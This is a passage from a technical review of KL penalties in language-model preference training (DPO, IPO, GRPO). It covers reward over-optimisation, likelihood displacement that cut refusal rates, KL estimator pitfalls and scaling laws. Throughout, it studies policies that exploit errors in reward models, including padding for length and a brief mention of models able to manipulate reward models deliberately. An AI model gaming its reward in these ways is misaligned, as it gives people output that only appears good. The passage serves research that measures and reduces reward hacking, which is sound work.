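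### Whether another divergence would help

Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance would be worse than a limit on KL, even with perfectly trustworthy people as the reference. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. A KL limit at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference model remains impossible under the policy.

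Chi-squared would penalise the one-off switch far more heavily than KL does. One plus the chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL), so a policy 10 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000, and at 20 nats the minimum is about 485 million. A limit of 100 on chi-squared would keep KL below 4.7 nats. That would probably have prevented the silent teacher, but it would also rule out every useful policy beyond that distance, including any at the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used. The underlying problem would remain, because chi-squared also measures distance from the imitator.

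### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a solution that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all plausible explanations of the human behaviour in its data. Their pessimistic imitator takes only the most plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, so it never takes an action that one of them rules out.

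With high probability, the true description of the people is among the explanations collected. In that case, the pessimistic probability of any action is no higher than the people's own, so a policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. A policy kept within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people, and it gives probability zero to any action they would never take. On this account, a distance penalty can be enough to exclude such actions, provided that the reference is cautious in this way.

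This caution has drawbacks. Where the explanations disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops to ask a person for help. An earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the need for them never disappears. A policy kept close to human behaviour may also lose some of the abilities that would make it better than people.

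Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that several separately trained models might serve as an approximation, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. All the models might share a blind spot, and the method would then allow the behaviour it is meant to exclude.

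## Whether the loss keeps the trained model near its reference

The guarantees for a KL penalty apply to a policy that stays within a known distance of the reference model, or that maximises the penalised objective. Training does not always produce such a policy. DPO does not sample responses from the policy during training, so it cannot measure how far the policy has moved. Online training samples responses and estimates the KL from them, but one popular way of doing so produces the gradient of a different divergence.

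### When labellers agree

For a pair of responses, let the gap h be the log density ratio of the first minus that of the second. The policy enters DPO's loss on the pair only through h. If labellers choose the first response with frequency p, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Its derivative is β(σ(βh) − p), so the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p, which gives

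$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At p = 0.9 and a beta of 0.1, the best gap is 22 nats, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.5 billion. At p = 1, the gap is infinite for any beta. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the KL penalty weakens as preferences get closer to unanimous.

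Labels often appear unanimous because many datasets have only one per pair. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the gap between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference should be 13.9 nats at a beta of 0.1, but with a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity. Even with three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the first response, which has the same effect.

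Training stops long before the gap, h, becomes infinite. The weight on each gradient step is σ(−βh), which starts at 0.5. With a beta of 0.1, it is still 0.1 when the gap reaches 22 nats. A larger beta makes the weight shrink at smaller gaps, which slows the policy's drift from the reference, but the final distance depends on when the developer stops training.

Training with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit unanimous labels, partly because developers regularise them. This underfitting keeps the rewards finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that dropping the reward model removes a source of regularisation.

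The infinite gap comes from the logarithm of the odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual objective maximises the average of ln(q/(1 − q)) minus the KL penalty, where q is the probability that a response beats an alternative. Raising q from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses q itself, so the reward of a response is its average probability of beating a response from the data, which cannot exceed 1.

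With τ as the penalty weight, the closed-form optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/τ). When there are only two responses, their rewards differ by p − 0.5, so the best gap is (p − 0.5)/τ. IPO reaches it without a reward model by minimising (h − 1/(2τ))² on each recorded choice. If a labeller chooses the second response instead, the gap changes sign, so the average loss is

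$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is the same gap.

| Frequency p | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 |

Part of the difference comes from how τ and beta are scaled. When labellers are nearly evenly split on a pair, a τ of 0.1 is equivalent to a beta of 0.4. With that beta, DPO's gap at p = 0.9 is only 5.5 nats. At p = 1, however, DPO's gap is infinite for any beta.

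The gap can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If a prompt had only two possible responses, each with a reference probability of one half, a model that never produced one of them would have an infinite gap but a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. Real prompts have a vast number of other possible responses, and neither loss directly controls their probabilities.

### What the loss leaves free

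*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) noted that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far either probability moves from its value under the reference model.

In the example with three responses, a policy close to the reference and one far from it can have exactly the same DPO loss. Suppose the data compare only the plain answer and the good one, labellers prefer the good one 73% of the time, and beta is 1. The loss is then lowest when the gap is 1. A policy that gives the plain answer 78% of the time, the good one 21% and the exploit 1% has this gap, at a KL of 0.07 nats. So does a policy that gives the plain answer 1.6% of the time, the good one 0.4% and the exploit 98%, at a KL of 4.4 nats, although it rarely gives either of the answers in the data.

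*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also points out that the logarithm makes it easier to widen the gap by suppressing the dispreferred response. If both responses have a probability of 0.10, adding 0.05 to the preferred one widens the gap by 0.41 nats, while subtracting 0.05 from the dispreferred one widens it by 0.69. If the sum of the two probabilities falls, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

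Pipano and colleagues traced this freedom to the choice of f. The f-DPO loss is consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset, so the policy can move probability to any other response without penalty. They proved that if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the best policy gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio of policy to reference probability at which f is lowest. For KL, c is 1/e, or about 37%.

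Their remedy is an f whose minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. They tested SquaredPO, which uses f(u) = (log u)²/2, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. They report that it reduced the problem while performing about as well as DPO. But this f is a poor choice against reward hacking when used as the penalty in the full objective. Its marginal penalty, (log u)/u, peaks at 0.37 when the ratio is about 2.7 and then falls towards zero, so it discourages concentration on a rare response even less than forward KL does.

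### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses do lose probability in real training runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

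Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
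| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, other forms of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |

The last row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with a different capital letter or a leading space. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. The pairs in those rows are close in meaning, and Razin and colleagues explain why this matters. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state, a vector for the text so far, with a vector for the token. Training on a pair pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of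 what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for Yes, (−1, 0) for No and (−1.2, 1) for Never. Training to prefer No over Never pushes the hidden state along (0.2, −1). This lowers the score of Never by 1.24 and that of No by 0.2, so the score of No rises relative to that of Never, as intended. But it also raises the score of Yes by 0.2, so Yes gains on both.

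For longer responses, the team derived a similarity score called CHES. Let a be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response, and b the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle a,b\rangle-\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also suggests that displacement may occur because updates on one response affect similar responses.

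Displacement made models much less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though the team was training them to refuse. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so the two answers in most pairs were very similar. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the fall was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

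Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar imitation term and found that preferred responses largely kept their probability, but it did not test whether they would have lost it without the term. IPO does not solve the problem, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with it too. It targets a finite gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but the probabilities of both can still fall.

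Displacement can also be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that if the best response is missing from the data, the model can only make it more likely by taking probability from responses that are in the data. They consider three responses whose features are evenly spaced along a line, each with a reference probability of one third. If training raises the middle response's log-probability 1 nat above that of one end, the shared features raise the other end, which is not in the data, 1 nat above the middle. The middle response's probability then falls from 33% to 24%, although labellers preferred it, and the unseen response's rises to 67%. This is good if the unseen response is the best one and bad if it is an exploit, but the loss is the same in both cases.

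Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. It is more likely to do harm where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at maths and reasoning.

### Why sampling from the policy matters

Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses. An offline method doesn't sample those responses during training, so it cannot detect when the policy starts producing responses that are absent from the data. Song and colleagues used this to prove a formal separation between offline and online training.

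Their proof uses three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. DPO trains on data about those two and learns implicit rewards that are slightly too low. Their probabilities therefore add up to less than 1, and the policy gives the remainder to the third response. With a beta of 0.1, if both implicit rewards are 0.01 too low, the third response gets a probability of 9.5%. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. IPO fails in a similar way.

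The KL divergence is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model's output layer does not normally produce. If the reference model gave the third response one time in a billion and the true rewards were equal, the same error would result in a KL divergence of about 1.7 nats. In nearly one case in ten, the policy would still give a response that no labeller had judged.

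Online training with a KL penalty rules this out if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The reference model has no penalty and scores at least −R, so the best policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective. Its own average reward is at most R, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference model to cover every response, while online training needs it to cover only policies within this KL limit. But the limit can be loose. With R = 1 and a beta of 0.1, it is 20 nats, far beyond the distance at which the general error bounds stop being informative.

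Song and colleagues tried to fix DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the policy. Their method, HyPO, needs no reward model and no labels for those responses. They compared it with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models and three training runs for each result.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
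| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO moved the policy 45 to 69 nats from the reference in one pass through the data, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues had kept their style policies at 6 and 10 nats. HyPO reduced DPO's distance by 29% to 40% and improved the win rate, and it kept KL lower than DPO over five passes. The experiment shows that DPO's built-in penalty is a weak substitute for one measured on the policy's own responses. HyPO's distances are still large, and the comparison did not test for reward hacking.

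### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so online training estimates it from the responses it samples. Let u be a sampled response's density ratio. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac1u-1+\log u.$$

The average of k₁ equals the KL divergence, but single values vary widely and can be negative. k₂ varies less, but its average is not the KL divergence. k₃ adds 1/u − 1 to k₁. This addition normally averages zero under the policy, so the average of k₃ also equals the KL divergence. k₃ is never negative, and it varies less than k₁ when the two models are close.

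*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good estimator of KL can make a poor penalty. A developer can put the estimator in the reward, where the program treats it as a fixed number and subtracts it from the response's score, or in the loss, where the program differentiates it. PPO usually has k₁ in the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has k₃ in the loss.

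The gradient of KL shows which placements work:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)\,(\log u+1)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log u\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The 1 disappears because probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. A correct penalty must therefore multiply each sampled response's gradient, ∇log π, by log u on average.

| Estimator and placement | Multiplier of ∇log π | Penalty it implements |
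|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | log u | KL |
| k₁ in the loss | 1 | None |
| k₂ in the loss | log u | KL |
| k₃ in the loss | 1 − 1/u | An approximation to KL |

With k₁ in the loss, the reference model's log-probability is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient. The remaining gradient averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. k₂ gives a biased estimate of KL but the correct gradient.

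Liu and colleagues describe k₃ in the loss as a first-order approximation, accurate only when u is close to 1. A short calculation shows that it is also the exact gradient of forward KL:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\nabla\log\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(1-\frac1u\right)\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

Developers who use k₃ this way have therefore chosen the divergence that barely penalises concentration on a rare response. When the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference does, the multiplier is 0.99 instead of 4.6, and it never exceeds 1. When the policy makes a response one hundredth as likely, the multiplier is −99 instead of −4.6, which can cause sudden large updates. These results come from treating a whole response as a single action, whereas many programs apply the formula to each token.

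k₃ can also mislead a developer who uses it only to monitor the distance. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve and estimated its KL divergence from a much wider one, which was 1.13 nats. In four trials, k₁ gave about 1.13 each time, but k₃ gave between 0.66 and 0.98. Its correct average depends on extremely rare samples with huge values, which even 10,000 draws usually miss.

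Two other details of the code can weaken or distort the penalty. Many programs reuse responses sampled from a slightly older policy, which requires a correction to their weights. PPO applies this correction to everything in the reward, including the penalty, but programs that place the penalty in the loss usually leave it uncorrected. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. If two rewards in a group of four are 0.99999 and the other two are 1.00001, they become about −0.87 and 0.87. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so for that prompt dividing has the same effect as making beta about 87,000 times smaller.

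Liu and colleagues tested the placements by training Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO at a beta of 0.5. The reward came from automatic checks of the answer and its format, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The table gives average scores on maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
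| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k₁ in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k₂ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k₃ in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, training with k₁ in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty. Late in the 7B run, the policy even drifted further from the reference model than it did without a penalty. k₂ kept the policy closer to the reference model than k₃ did and made training steadier, but most of its benchmark scores were slightly lower. Both penalties held back learning considerably, as expected from a heavy penalty when the reward is accurate. The comparison used only one value of beta, so a lighter k₂ penalty might have matched k₃'s scores.

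## Whether quality falls at distances the penalty allows

A policy's answers may get worse even if it stays at a known KL divergence from its reference model. Checking this requires judging true quality at many points in a training run, which is slow and expensive with human judges. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human labellers. Most later measurements also use a model as the judge, so they share this design's main weakness.

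### A gold reward model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to optimise the proxy score, and treated the gold score as the true reward.

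The team optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If a response outscores a fraction F of the reference model's responses, its density ratio under this procedure is nFⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm over the chosen responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty except in one experiment.

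One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n sampling chose as n grew.

| n | KL (nats) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 1.4 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
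| 30,000 | 9.3 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues caution that results for individual prompts do not follow the smooth trend of the averages. The last row also shows a limit of the gold model, which scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

### Where the fitted curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score R fitted these two formulas:

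$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The score is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting policy at zero. The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but this report uses beta for the penalty weight.) A larger a makes the gain faster, and a larger b makes it run out sooner.

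Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold very close to the starting policy.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

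| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

Gao and colleagues plotted the coefficients but did not list their values, so the values in this example are invented. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or an n of about 147. The score at this peak is 0.8 standard deviations above its starting value, and it returns to that starting value at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the peak is at 16 nats with a score of 1.0. Reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves this peak to 55 nats and raises its score to 1.5. A distance that is safe with one reward model can therefore be far too large with a slightly worse one.

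As the proxy reward model grew, *b* fell smoothly, while *a* barely changed for reinforcement learning. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

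The shape of the curves says something about the kind of error involved. Suppose that the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. The real share of any proxy gain is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the gain in the reward model's score is real, and the true reward never falls. The gold score did fall, so the reward model must have made other errors too. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty is meant to exclude such responses.

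### Why the penalty resembled early stopping

In the one experiment with a KL penalty, the policy and the reward model both had 1.2 billion parameters. With a heavier penalty, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given KL its gold score was the same as that of a policy trained without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would therefore have given the same quality.

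The penalty raised the proxy score at each distance, as the theory predicts. The closed-form optimum has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its distance or closer, because a policy within that distance with a higher proxy reward would also score higher on the penalised objective. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows conversely that, among policies with at least a given average proxy reward, the one with the smallest KL has the same form. Neither result concerns the true reward. In the experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider with the penalty than without it.

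Lambert states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but these curves do not show that. The disagreement may be due to training settings, since Gao and colleagues had some evidence that their result was particularly sensitive to them. Their unpenalised runs were also restrained, because PPO discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the policy's drift from the starting model. The team did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

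*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that people gave poor ratings to policies trained with a KL weight of 0 or 2, and that the best weight was around 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because a run of fixed length may end well past the peak if it has no penalty, and may never get near it if the penalty is very heavy.

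The early-stopping result weakens the case for the KL penalty but does not make it useless. A developer who knew the distance at which quality peaks could use either the penalty or early stopping to end training there. But the penalty did not make the policy better at a given distance in this experiment, so the developer would still need to know where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues list several other limits of their study. The gold model and the proxies may share errors that people would notice, and labels may not reflect what people really want. The main experiments covered one set of instructions and two policy sizes, although they saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT, a question-answering project. Their models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not apply to models that can.

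### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same pattern would appear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The losses on a pair are as follows, where h is the gap between the log density ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

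| Method | Loss | When the loss stops widening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Never |
| IPO | (βh − 1)² | At h = 1/β, and it narrows any larger gap |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | At h = 1/β, but it leaves larger gaps alone |

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs and seven values of beta for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the team used the models' win rates in place of a gold score.

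With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as beta decreased and the policies ended further from the reference model. Runs with a wide KL budget usually had their best win rate after only a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. SLiC performed similarly to DPO even though, like IPO, it stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses at a finite value, so a finite target alone probably does not explain IPO's advantage.

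Rafailov and colleagues also found that the curve from reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that curve, so the data support the conclusion that win rates rise and then fall as d grows, but don't show which formula is right. They saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's HH conversations.

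A method without a separate reward model, such as DPO, can still over-optimise because its policy contains an implicit reward. Training fits that reward to a limited set of pairs, and any errors it makes on other responses are immediately errors in the policy. A separate reward model may also overrate an unseen response, but the policy exploits that error only if it samples that response. In DPO, overrating a response and making it more likely are the same change, and the loss does not directly control the probabilities of responses outside the data.

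Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a small artificial task in which a recurrent network made three choices in a row, each from three options. They trained it on three example sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. The pattern was similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although results varied a good deal between runs.

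Their other explanation concerns individual tokens. In DPO, a model's score for the next token can be interpreted as an estimate Q of the reward still to come. The estimate for an unfinished text combines the estimates for every possible next token:

$$V=\beta\log\sum_{\text{tokens}}e^{Q/\beta}.$$

The sum includes tokens that never follow that text in the data. With a small beta, V is close to the largest single estimate, so one overestimate for an unseen token can raise the estimate for the text before it. This would make a light penalty more dangerous than its effect on distance alone suggests, but the team did not test it directly.

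The decline did not show in the training statistics. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same problem in ordinary preference training, where a run can look healthy long after quality has peaked.

### Length exploitation

Length is the best-known feature that preference training exploits. Long answers are common under the reference model, so a KL penalty does little to prevent padding. If the lengths of the reference model's answers are normally distributed, a policy can raise its average length by k standard deviations with a KL divergence of only k²/2 nats, which is 0.5 nats for one standard deviation and 2 nats for two.

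Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length explains the implicit reward by fitting a straight line between each response's length and its log density ratio. Length explained more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in policies with a small KL budget than in those with a large one. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a heavy penalty limits how far a policy can move from the reference model but may steer it towards superficial features such as length.

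The team also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length-correction term. This changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but the hump remained and may have become worse. At small KL, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, although it did better when the comparison accounted for length. The correction removes the advantage of length, but the policy can still exploit other errors in the preferences.

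### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Work with newer models raises doubts about whether distance from the reference model is the right quantity to plot. *RePO* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with a preference method that has no reference model, and varied how strongly it filtered the training pairs. GPT-4 win rates again rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted them accurately, even though d was now a margin between preferred and dispreferred responses instead of a measure based on KL. A good fit to this curve is therefore weak evidence that distance from a reference model causes the decline.

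Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given number of labels can support, a relationship for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean formula. They model the possible responses as having independent true rewards drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, a KL budget of K, and a probability p that any given response is relevant to the prompt, they prove that

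$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with K is the sub-Gaussian bound from the case for KL, applied to the true reward instead of the error. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response in the comparisons, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about s√(2 log N) above the average.

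The budget should therefore grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 92,000 comparisons would support only about 11 nats. Song and colleagues' DPO policies, also trained to summarise Reddit posts, moved 45 to 69 nats. These figures are only roughly comparable, because real rewards are not independent and a model can learn about one response from another.

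To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold score for best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and for an approximation to the KL-penalised optimum. Both peaks grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n, but log M alone explained 99.0%. The difference between the two fits was clearer with the larger proxies.

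These results explain why gains level off, but not why quality falls. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, if the proxy equals the best estimate of the true reward given the data, it is correct on average, so optimising it harder does no harm. Quality can fall only when the proxy is worse than this, as trained reward models are. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a softened form of best-of-n. Its bound on true reward contains a gain term and an error term, both of which grow with the strength of optimisation, so an intermediate strength is best.

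*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a test that trains the policy. Qwen3 models learned to write stories through an online form of DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of stories from the current policy and uses a judge model to choose between them. A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale, as in chess.

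With a judge that answered without reasoning first, the lightest penalty produced the highest peak gold rating. The peak rose from 357 at a beta of 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002, although not every reduction in beta raised it. These runs lasted only 260 steps and may have ended before quality started to fall. The recorded KL values had been smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues warn against using them to infer a safe distance.

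Other runs in the same study did decline. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering, peaked at a rating of 803 and ended at 501. With such a judge, the larger 8-billion policy peaked sooner than the 4-billion one, at about step 130 rather than step 320. In the 2022 experiments, policy size made almost no difference to the KL at which quality peaked. These findings may not conflict, because the first is about the number of training steps before the peak and the second is about the KL at the peak.

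The gold ratings in the later study may not measure story quality reliably. One of the best-rated policies of its size began 94% of its stories with the same line. If readers would mind that repetition, the gold judge was missing part of what makes a story good, and the policy may have been exploiting the gold judge as well. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, the policies with clearly higher gold ratings won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

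### Equal distance, different quality

Each of these curves plots quality against distance for a single method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same decline, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly the two methods optimise. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. In an online discussion, one team member said they had used KL mostly because earlier work had.

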